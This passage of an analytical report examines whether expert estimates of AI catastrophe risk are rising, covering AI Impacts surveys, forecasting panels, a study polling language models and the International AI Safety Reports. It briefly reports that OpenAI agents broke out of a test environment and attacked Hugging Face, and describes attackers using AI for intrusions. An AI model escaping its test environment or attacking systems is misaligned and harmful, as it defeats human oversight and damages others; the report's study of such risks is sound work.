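| **Mean** | **16.0%** | **16.3%** |
| **Share answering at least 10%** | **45%** | **51%** |

A change in the answers of six people in a hundred is enough to double the median, but it adds only 0.3 points to the mean. The actual mean rose by 2.1 points, so something else must have changed, probably among the higher answers. The other 1.8 points could come from four or five more people in every hundred saying 50% instead of 10%. That would be more interesting than the change behind the median, because it would mean that a small group had become much more worried.

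The same rounding can also hide a rise. If the share of respondents answering at least 10% had risen from 40% to 49% between two editions, the median would still have been 5% in both. So the flat medians from 2016 to 2023 are weaker evidence of unchanged views than they look, just as the doubling in 2024 is weaker evidence of a large change.

### Whether the rise is larger than chance

Even if researchers' views had stayed exactly the same, two groups of respondents would give slightly different averages. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a study that put the general question to 241 language models, also gives the spread of the human answers from 2023. Their standard deviation was 23 points, and the middle 90% of them ran from 0% to 70%. With 1,321 answers, the standard error of the 2023 mean is

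23 / √1,321 ≈ 0.63 points

For 2024, suppose that half of the 1,489 respondents got the general wording, as in 2023, and that their answers were just as spread out. The standard error is then about 0.84 points, and the standard error of the difference between the two means is

√(0.63² + 0.84²) ≈ 1.05 points

The rise of 2.1 points is almost exactly two standard errors, about the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The 95% interval runs from about zero to 4.2 points. If only a third of the 2024 respondents got the general wording, the interval widens to between −0.3 and 4.5 points, which includes zero.

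The share of people answering at least 10%, with all three wordings combined, can also be tested for a change between 2023 and 2024. In 2024 it was 51% of 1,489 people. The 2023 share has to be inferred from other results, which put it between about 41% and 50%. The upper limit follows from the combined median, which was 5%. The lower limit follows from the results for each wording: roughly a quarter of respondents got the wording about control, where the share was 51%, and the share was at least 38% on the other wordings. The result of the test depends on where in that range the true figure lies.

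| Share in 2023 | Rise to 2024 | Probability of a difference this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 10 points | Below 0.01% |
| 45% | 6 points | 0.02% |
| 48% | 3 points | 6% |
| 50% | 1 point | 54% |

The rise is clearly larger than chance would explain if the 2023 share was 47% or lower, and doubtful if it was higher. Together with the test of the mean, this suggests a real but modest increase among the people who replied. The tests treat both groups as random samples of the same population, so they can't rule out that a different kind of researcher replied in 2024.

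### Arrival dates and everyday harms

Expected arrival dates for HLMI moved much more than the risk answers did, and at a different time. Each respondent gives three combinations of a year and a probability. The expected date comes from fitting a curve to each respondent's answers, averaging the curves, and taking the year in which the average reaches 50%. Respondents also answer questions about the "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

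| Year with a 50% chance | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

Some accounts, including Portfolio, give 2059 as the HLMI date for 2022, the figure AI Impacts first reported. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that cleaner data and small changes to the code later moved it to 2060. That one-year shift is as large as the whole change between the 2016 and 2022 editions.

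The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but none of the risk medians changed. It moved only five years earlier between 2023 and 2024, when the general risk median doubled. If earlier arrival were the main reason for higher risk answers, the larger increase should have come in 2023. The median is a coarse measure and could have missed a rise that year, but the dates still don't offer a simple explanation for the 2024 increase.

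The dates also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put an even chance of HLMI 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues combine both formats. Even the 34-year estimate was shorter than the previous edition's combined estimate of 37 years, so the shift towards earlier dates appears in either format. The shift was much smaller for individual tasks such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay. Across 32 tasks, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023, and it moved later for 11 of them.

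Concern about more ordinary harms did not rise with the median risk estimate. In 2023, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information through AI, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, according to the news site DailyAI. In 2024, 83% did. Roughly 70% of respondents in 2024 were worried about authoritarian control of populations, and roughly 70% about growing inequality. Each had already worried more than half of respondents in 2023. Powerful AI with badly set goals worried 46%.

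This is some evidence against researchers having simply become more pessimistic about everything, because general pessimism should have raised their concern about deepfakes as well as the probability they gave to extinction. The evidence is limited, though, because a figure that starts at 86% has little room to rise, and concern about deepfakes could have eased for other reasons, such as people getting used to them.

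Portfolio reports that in 2024, 34% of respondents were most optimistic about a faster pace of AI development over the next five years, 34% about a slower one and 29% about the current one. The share favouring a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9%. This is consistent with a small group becoming much more worried, which could also explain part of the rise in the mean.

### Objections to the survey

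The most common complaint is that too few people reply. AI Impacts answers that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was only around 10%. A survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which used similar recruiting methods, had a 4% response rate.

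A low response rate matters most if worried people are more likely to reply. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and by paying people for their time. About 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit out of annoyance at the extinction questions. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People who had given the subject little or very little thought gave the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else.

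Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate, and they generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. A fully representative sample might therefore have given a higher estimate of risk.

These replies convincingly defend the 5% figure for 2023, but they don't show that the rise in 2024 was real, because a small bias that changes between editions can look like a trend. The response rate fell by a third between those editions. To estimate how much that could matter, suppose that everyone with a particular interest in the subject gives an answer of at least 10%, as do 40% of other people. With the interested group at 10.3% of respondents, 46% of all respondents answer at least 10%. If the response rate then falls from 15% to 10% only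 because other people stop replying, the interested group grows to about 15.5% of respondents. The share answering at least 10% rises to 49% without anyone changing their mind, which is almost enough to double the median from 5% to 10%.

Those assumptions are deliberately extreme. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave answers that were similar to the rest or only somewhat higher, so the true effect was probably much smaller. A good check would be to see whether the median also rose to 10% among the 2024 respondents who had given the subject little thought.

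Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the survey frames its questions about extinction, as well as its links to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. AI Impacts replies that it asks about catastrophe in four different ways and gets similar answers each time. Before launching the survey, it also asks test respondents to think aloud as they answer, to find questions that people misunderstand.

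People who rarely work with probabilities may also say 5% when they mean something far smaller. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), people saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely to explain its results, because someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%. It also knows of no replication of the experiment. That reply seems fair, but an effect this large is a good reason not to treat the 5% or the 10% as a measurement. The effect is less of a problem for the trend, since AI Impacts used the same answer format in every edition.

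The move from two venues to six in 2023 could have changed the results, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the original and the added venues had similar opinions. The move also can't explain the latest rise, because the last two editions used the same six venues.

The shortage of people from frontier AI companies is harder to deal with. AI Impacts found in 2023 that researchers in industry and in academia both had medians of at least 5%, but "industry" includes many companies that are far from the frontier. If people at the leading companies publish less each year, they will gradually drop out of the series. Nobody can tell from the survey whether that raises or lowers the reported risk. People at these companies may see more dangerous systems than other researchers do, but they have also chosen to work on them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*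 warns that surveys of experts may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

AI Impacts also concedes that it doesn't know which catastrophes respondents have in mind. Some mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their comments, and extinction may account for only a small part of the 5% or 10%. If news about AI led more researchers to think of permanent disempowerment when they read the question, their answers could rise from one survey to the next even if their estimates of extinction risk didn't change.

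### After December 2024

AI Impacts published the 2024 results in September 2026, when AI risk was prominent in the news. That July, AI agents from OpenAI had broken out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development. The researchers answered the survey before these events, so the doubled median was not a response to them. The series contains no answers from 2025 or 2026.

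The polls that newspapers and websites ran in the autumn of 2026 can't fill the gap. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. The poll asked about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at one Swedish university put the risk at 60–80%, while others called it low or refused to estimate it. The deadline alone means the answers can't be compared with those to AI Impacts' general question.

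Another poll, by the website Cybernews, surveyed 103 researchers in October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% of them found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The poll asked about a different harm and deadline, and used a verbal scale instead of a percentage. Even if the 103 people were a random sample, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, as large as the biggest rise consistent with the AI Impacts figures.

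Surveys that ask almost the same question are still hard to compare if they ask different people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the general question to the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event began, the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2% in 2023. The study attributes the gap mainly to the audience's self-selection and makeup, changes in the wording and answer format, and the two years of AI progress between the surveys. Because all of these differed at once, the study can't show how much of the gap came from the passage of time.

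## Reading forecasting panels and repeated elicitations

Forecasting panels could solve one of the main problems with the AI Impacts surveys, because the organisers know who is on a panel and can ask the same people again. However, no panel seems to have published a second set of answers to a question about AI catastrophe. The closest evidence of a trend is a comparison between a 2022 forecasting tournament and a 2026 panel. The experts' long-run figures are lower in the 2026 panel, probably because different experts took part.

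### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the tournament's 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. The rest were experts on AI or on other threats, such as nuclear war. Over four stages they made forecasts, wrote their reasons and revised both while working in teams. The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good explanations, to encourage participants to persuade each other.

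Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 for many decades, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and they scored better the closer they got.

The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. In a post she wrote with the institute, Rose Hadshar reports that the 30 AI experts who answered gave a median chance of catastrophe by 2100 of 12%, while the 88 superforecasters gave 2.13%. For extinction, the median was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

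The experts' 12% comes from a small group, and the estimate changes with which experts are counted. The median was 3% among the five AI experts, a fifth of the group, who best predicted other people's answers. The best-scoring superforecasters were also less worried than the rest. These lower numbers aren't necessarily more accurate. Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they may just know each other's opinions well. Short-term accuracy doesn't settle the question either, because the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

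### How little four months of argument changed

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" among participants over the tournament, with large disagreements remaining. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this as puzzling if people weigh evidence impartially, but less so if they look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially about a distant future in which nobody will soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

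If people rarely change their minds, a panel's average depends heavily on its membership. Suppose every AI expert says 12% and every superforecaster says 2.13%. A panel of 30 experts and 88 superforecasters has a mean of 4.6%. If the next edition has equal numbers of each, the mean rises by about half, to 7.1%, even though nobody has changed their answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people because they disagreed about AI. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The answers also depended on how the institute defined the harm. When it asked about more than 60% of humans dying within five years, the median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% in the sceptical group.

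### The panel's 2026 forecasts

The institute's newer project collects forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. The panel's ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered major risks from AI.

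The experts estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median estimate was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

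The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, so we can look at AI's share of the total risk. The median expert attributed about 67% to AI if AI progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. This share is useful to elicit again because it stays the same when someone inflates every probability by the same factor.

Most of the forecasters thought a much smaller disaster was likely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave it 35%. The superforecasters rated this event slightly more likely than the experts did, although in the tournament they had rated catastrophe far less likely. Which group is more pessimistic can therefore depend on the harm being forecast.

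### Comparing the tournament with the panel

The two catastrophe questions are close in wording, but they differ in other ways.

| | Tournament, 2022 | Panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years | AI kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period |
| Deadlines | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| Condition | None | Slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 |
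| Experts | 30 AI experts | Members of a large panel from industry, academia and policy |
| Procedure | Months of debate in teams, with rewards | A monthly survey |

The harm and the deadlines match almost exactly, so the main obstacle to a direct comparison of the numbers is the condition. It is possible to remove the condition roughly. In 2025 the panel's experts gave, on average, a 28% chance to a similar slow scenario and 23% to a similar rapid one, which leaves 49% for something in between. Suppose that the risk with in-between progress is no lower than with slow progress and no higher than with rapid progress. The overall risk by 2100 is then at least

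0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 2% + 0.23 × 10% ≈ 3.8%

and at most

0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 10% + 0.23 × 10% ≈ 7.8%

The same calculation works for the other deadlines.

| Catastrophe by | Tournament experts, 2022 | Panel experts, slow progress | Panel experts, rapid progress | Implied overall figure, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 2050 | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1.9–3.9% |
| 2100 | 12% | 2% | 10% | 3.8–7.8% |

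These ranges are rough, because they combine averages with medians and the experts may have changed their view of the scenarios since 2025. Still, the conclusion for 2100 doesn't depend much on the weights, because even if the experts had been certain of rapid progress, their figure would have been 10%, below the 12% from 2022.

The panel's lower figures for 2050 and 2100 probably reflect the broader group it draws on rather than a decline in experts' concern. The tournament's 30 AI experts had agreed to spend months debating threats to humanity, which would appeal most to people who already took those threats seriously. The tournament's participants also argued in teams before giving their final answers, but that probably mattered less, since their answers changed little.

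The 2030 figures, by contrast, may reflect a real increase in risk. The 2026 range includes the 2022 figure, but the panel answered with only about half as much time left before the deadline, so even the low end of the range implies a higher risk per year than the tournament's experts gave. These are differences between fractions of a percent, though, so it is hard to put much weight on them.

There is no similar comparison for superforecasters, since the institute's summary of the ninth wave gives only the experts' medians for catastrophe.

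A proper repeat of the tournament would also have to account for earlier expected dates for advanced AI. Some participants answered a follow-up survey after the tournament. The superforecasters among them had given a median forecast of 0.225% for extinction by 2100 in the tournament. In the follow-up, their median was 1% assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The corresponding medians for the experts who answered the follow-up were 2% and 6%.

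In spring 2026, the panel's superforecasters gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2047 if they do. This implies a chance of roughly 40% by 2047 and more by 2070. If superforecasters still put extinction at 1% given AGI, their overall figure would now be at least 0.4%, nearly double the 2022 figure, even though they would consider AGI no more dangerous than before. The panel's definition of AGI covers only mainly non-physical work, so this calculation is only illustrative. It still suggests that a repeat survey should ask about the risk given AGI as well as the overall risk.

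### A repeated question about impact

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question that the panel answered in summer 2025 and again nine months later, about how much AI will change society by 2040. Panellists used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The top level, 10, is for changes as large as the rise of humans.

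The institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The same people answered the same question, so changes in wording or membership can't explain the rise. The rise also came from a minority of participants, since 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level.

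The change looks much larger when measured by the share of these experts who rated level 8 most likely, which rose from 38% to 53%. A panellist who had rated levels 7 and 8 almost equally likely could switch after a tiny change in view, much as a few survey respondents can make a median double.

This rise is the best evidence of a trend from any of the panels, but it isn't evidence about risk, because a technology can reach level 9 by curing diseases or by causing disasters. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The rise does suggest that panellists now expect more from AI, which could push up an unconditional risk forecast by making rapid progress seem more likely.

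The Forecasting Research Institute has not yet repeated the catastrophe questions from its ninth wave. The tenth wave turned to possible benefits such as longer lives and greater wealth, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The ninth wave closed a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so asking the same people the same conditional questions now could show whether the attack changed how dangerous they consider rapid progress.

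### The Summit on Existential Security

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders in work on AI safety and other threats to humanity. In February 2026, before the meeting, attendees estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" in a survey. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full set ran from 5% to 95%.

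These figures are much higher than those from the tournament, but the question was much broader. It covered every cause, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and it counted disempowerment as well as extinction. One attendee put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Attendees also differed on what disempowerment meant. One excluded a future in which humanity deliberately hands control to AI successors that share many of its values.

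The group was also far from representative of experts, because the organisers invited people for their full-time work on preventing human extinction. People who do that work have usually concluded that the danger is serious. The 25% reasonably summarises what this community believes, but not what AI experts in general believe.

The summit also took place in 2023, but no earlier answers to the same question seem to be public, so the 25% is a baseline rather than part of a trend. If the organisers repeat the survey, a different guest list could easily affect the result more than attendees changing their minds. The 59 answers had a standard deviation of 24 points, so the mean has a standard error of about 3 points even if attendees are treated as a random sample. The means of two surveys with this size and spread would need to differ by roughly 9 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

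The survey gives some evidence on whether expecting advanced AI sooner leads people to estimate higher risk. The median attendee gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Attendees with earlier dates tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Because this correlation compares different people, it doesn't show how much one attendee would raise their risk estimate after moving their own date earlier.

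### The Delphi study as a baseline

For their Delphi study of 24 AI risks, Saeri and colleagues asked experts the same questions three times within a single edition, in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, they sent the experts charts of everyone's ratings, along with the experts' anonymous written reasons and a summary of those reasons. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

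Any change in the ratings between those rounds came mostly from experts seeing what others thought, since little else had time to change, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a trend in the danger. The survey also filled in each expert's previous answers automatically, which encouraged experts to keep them. Averages could also shift without any expert revising an answer, if those who dropped out had unusual views. The study's main text gives the final ratings but doesn't show how far they had moved since the first round. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so a later team could calculate that movement, and would need to do so before comparing this study with a survey that asks its questions only once.

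In their final ratings, which assumed no added AI-specific safeguards, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by September 2030 (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%). Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21.0%, followed by concentration of power at 18.0%. These ratings are a baseline for later panels. If a new panel of similar size had equally varied opinions, its estimate for dangerous capabilities would have to differ by about 7 points to be distinguishable from chance.

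Comparing the Delphi results with the forecasting panel's gives some idea of how much the choice of method matters. The panel's experts gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event occurred, they gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Together, these estimates imply about a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to catastrophe from a single type of risk over a slightly shorter period, even though their threshold for deaths was a million instead of 50.

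Part of the difference comes from the definitions, because the Delphi study also counted harms such as the collapse of democratic norms and didn't require a single event. Its experts also rated only the risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject, and that volunteers for such a study may be more concerned than other experts. The panel also varied by risk, with between 34 and 163 people rating each one.

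A team running a successor study would also have to decide whether to keep the deadline of September 2030, which would leave less time for harm to occur, or ask about the following five years. It would also have to decide whether to change the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues originally counted losses above $10 billion as catastrophic, but raised the threshold to $100 billion after a pilot test because some AI risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. If such losses keep growing, a future team may want to raise the threshold again. That would make the new scale more sensible but break the comparison with 2025, unless the team also asked about the old threshold.

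### Asking language models

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The human researchers who answered the same question in 2023 gave far more varied answers.

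Newer models' estimates of the chance of catastrophe weren't clearly higher. The estimated odds rose by a factor of 1.06 for each later year of release (95% interval 0.92 to 1.22). Starting from 10%, that is a rise of about half a percentage point a year, with an interval from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 1.9. The newer models' estimates were closer together, and the top of their stated uncertainty ranges was higher.

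More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13% at the most expensive. This may be because more capable models, which tend to cost more, recognise more danger. It may also reflect differences in training data or in how developers taught the models to answer sensitive questions. The study can't separate these explanations.

In the comparison by release date, every model received the same prompt on the same day, so a change in method can't have created or hidden a trend. But the answers are very weak evidence about the risk itself. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which may include published surveys and arguments about them, so the 241 models can't be treated as 241 independent experts. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

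The models' 10% probably didn't come from the latest AI Impacts survey, because half of the models were released before March 2026 and AI Impacts published its new median in September. But the same number had already appeared in many other places, including the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of existential catastrophe from AI. If a future study finds that models have moved to 15%, researchers should first check whether the people whose writing the models were trained on had started to say 15%.

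### Which series can show a trend

| Series | Repeated question? | Direction | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | No | None | A baseline for superforecasters; only about 30 AI experts |
| Panel's catastrophe forecasts, 2026 | No | None | A good baseline if the same people answer again |
| Tournament experts and panel experts | Almost the same harm and deadlines, with different conditions | Lower for 2050 and 2100; unclear for 2030 | Poor, because different experts answered |
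| Panel's question on AI's impact by 2040 | Yes, after nine months | Slightly up | Good, but it measures impact and not risk |
| Summit survey, 2026 | No earlier answers found | None | Poor; covers all causes and depends on the guest list |
| Delphi study, 2025 | Only between rounds of one edition | None between editions | A detailed baseline if a successor keeps the scale and procedure |
| Language models, 2026 | The same question for models of different ages, all on one day | No clear change with release date | Good between models, but weak evidence about the risk |

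## Reading successive international reports on AI safety

Forecasting panels produce numerical estimates but have hardly ever repeated their questions about catastrophe. The International AI Safety Report has reviewed many of the same risks three times since 2024, but it doesn't give any of them a probability or grade, so readers have to compare wording to judge whether the assessed risk level has risen.

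Governments agreed to support the series at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim report of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), and 96 to the first full report of January 2025, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). More than 100 helped with the second full report of February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which appears to be the latest. All three reports cover general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

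Bengio's team also published two shorter Key Updates in late 2025, because AI was changing too fast for a yearly report. October's *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) reported that models had learned to reason step by step and to work alone for longer, which created new challenges in biological risk, cyber security and AI oversight. November's *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered safeguards. Bengio saw tangible progress, but he found it often uncertain how well the measures prevent harm.

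The October update shouldn't count as another point in the series. It covers only areas where especially large changes had occurred, so it left out risks that had stayed the same. A series of such updates would nearly always seem to show change.

### Coding the wording

A reader who expects the risk to rise will notice alarming phrases in the latest edition and forget similar ones in the first. Coding, which means sorting passages into fixed categories by written rules, gives some protection against this. For each risk in each edition, the coder records:

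1. What the passage covers, since a section can keep its subject and gain or lose parts of it.
2. The main claim about systems that exist now, kept apart from any claim about future systems.
3. The evidence behind the claim, such as test scores, experiments on people, reported incidents or expert opinion.
4. The uncertainty that the writers state.
5. Any explicit statement about what has changed since the last edition. Both full reports contain many of these.

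The coder then compares neighbouring editions and gives each change one or more of four codes. *More capable systems* means AI can do more of what the harm requires. *More evidence of harm* means people have used AI to cause the harm, or AI has caused it by failing. *Changed conclusion* means the writers now consider the danger itself greater or smaller, with or without new evidence. *Fuller coverage* means they discuss something they previously left out.

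Two people should code the passages independently, ideally with dates and model names hidden, and then compare results. Simple agreement can flatter them. Suppose they judge whether the wording became more serious in 20 pairs of passages, and agree on 16 of them, or 80%. If each answered "more serious" for 15 of the 20, luck alone would produce agreement on 62.5% (0.75² + 0.25²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for luck:

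κ = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these two coders agree only moderately. Correcting for chance matters here because most passages in the series become more serious, and two coders who always answered "more serious" would agree every time without reading the passages.

### The wording in three editions

One sentence has a rough counterpart in every edition, so it is the closest thing the series has to an anchor question. The interim report said that risks such as large-scale labour market impacts, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control "could emerge". The first full report said that evidence of the same risks was "gradually emerging". The 2026 report described some risks as "already materialising".

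The last step is smaller than it looks because by 2026 the sentence covered every risk in the report, including scams and fake intimate images, which the interim report had already described as relatively well documented.

The 2026 report also narrowed its choice of risks, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. This probably made its average tone graver, since those risks are the most likely to grow as AI improves. The climate embers for severe regional risks had a higher average rating for a similar reason.

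Individual risks are therefore a better guide than the overall tone.

| Risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | No "clear current threat" (biology only) | AI is "lowering some barriers" to making weapons | AI matches or exceeds experts on many relevant tests |
| Cyberattack | "No substantial evidence" that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | Attack skills have improved but "still cannot beat human experts" | "Strong evidence" that criminals and state-backed groups use AI |
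| Loss of control | "No significant loss of control risk" from current systems | Evidence is "gradually emerging" | Current systems "lack the capabilities" |
| Labour markets | Many economists expect new jobs to offset losses, partly or completely | Evidence is "gradually emerging" | "No effect on overall employment", but signs of harm to young workers |

The codes below come from a single reading of these texts, so a second coder might dispute some of them.

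### Biological and chemical weapons

Reported risk rose most clearly for biological weapons. In May 2024, the few available studies gave no clear evidence that AI could help someone obtain a pathogen more easily than the internet could. Eight months later, the first full report cited models whose instructions for creating pathogens and toxins surpassed plans by experts with a PhD. On OpenAI's questions about releasing a biological weapon, accuracy rose from 15% with GPT-4o (May 2024) to 80% with o1 (September 2024).

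By 2026 the evidence went beyond exam-style questions. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. They also cite a developer's uplift study, which compared people using AI with people using only the internet. AI substantially helped with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier uplift studies found small effects or none, though their samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative.

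These changes count as more capable systems and a changed conclusion, but not as more evidence of harm, because the new evidence comes from tests rather than attacks. Some experts still think most novices would be stopped by the difficulty of getting equipment and regulated materials and of carrying out complex laboratory work. The 2026 report calls for larger studies to confirm the newer results.

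Part of the change comes from fuller coverage. The interim report explicitly left out an assessment of chemical weapons because too little scientific work existed. The January 2025 statements about chemical weapons can't be an upward revision, because there was no earlier assessment to revise.

"There is no clear evidence that AI helps" and "we can't rule out that AI helps" can both be true of the same model, although they sound like different levels of risk. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices build weapons. A writer who moves from the first phrase to the second may only have shifted the burden of proof. In this series the test results changed too, so the rise in risk looks real, but a coder who recorded only the phrases couldn't tell.

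### Cyberattacks

For cyberattacks, the biggest change is in the evidence that attackers are using AI. In May 2024, AI could hack a highly insecure website by itself but apparently couldn't carry out multi-step attacks. By January 2025 it was much better at finding software vulnerabilities, and state-sponsored groups had reportedly used it for tasks such as translating technical papers and fixing scripts. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people involved only for critical decisions.

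A coder should check when each piece of evidence first appeared. The interim report's section on cyber offence doesn't mention state-sponsored groups, but the next edition does. The addition reflects fuller coverage if investigators had published their findings about these groups before May 2024, and more evidence of harm if they published them later.

Comparing figures between reports can also be misleading. Both full reports give a figure from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In the 2025 report, o1 detected 79% of the vulnerabilities, up from 21% for GPT-4o. The 2026 report gives 77%, but that figure is for a competitor's complete system in the final phase, which had to find flaws that the organisers had planted in real-world software. The 79% was for a language model alone, so the lower figure doesn't mean that AI got worse at hacking.

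The conclusion about total harm from cyberattacks has changed much less than the evidence that attackers use AI. The January 2025 report said AI would probably tip the balance towards attackers only under specific conditions, for example if defenders couldn't get the same tools. The 2026 report said it was still uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more, and whether AI had made cyberattacks more frequent or severe overall.

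The report included statistics showing that attacks were increasing, such as a 32% rise in identity-based attacks in the first half of 2025. But recorded attacks can also increase because defenders get better at detecting them, and the report described AI's contribution to data and password theft as limited. Readers comparing editions must likewise work out whether a reported increase reflects more risk or better detection.

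Bengio and colleagues knew of no real-world attack that AI had carried out alone from start to finish. Their evidence predates December 2025, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the next edition will have to re-examine that statement.

### Loss of control

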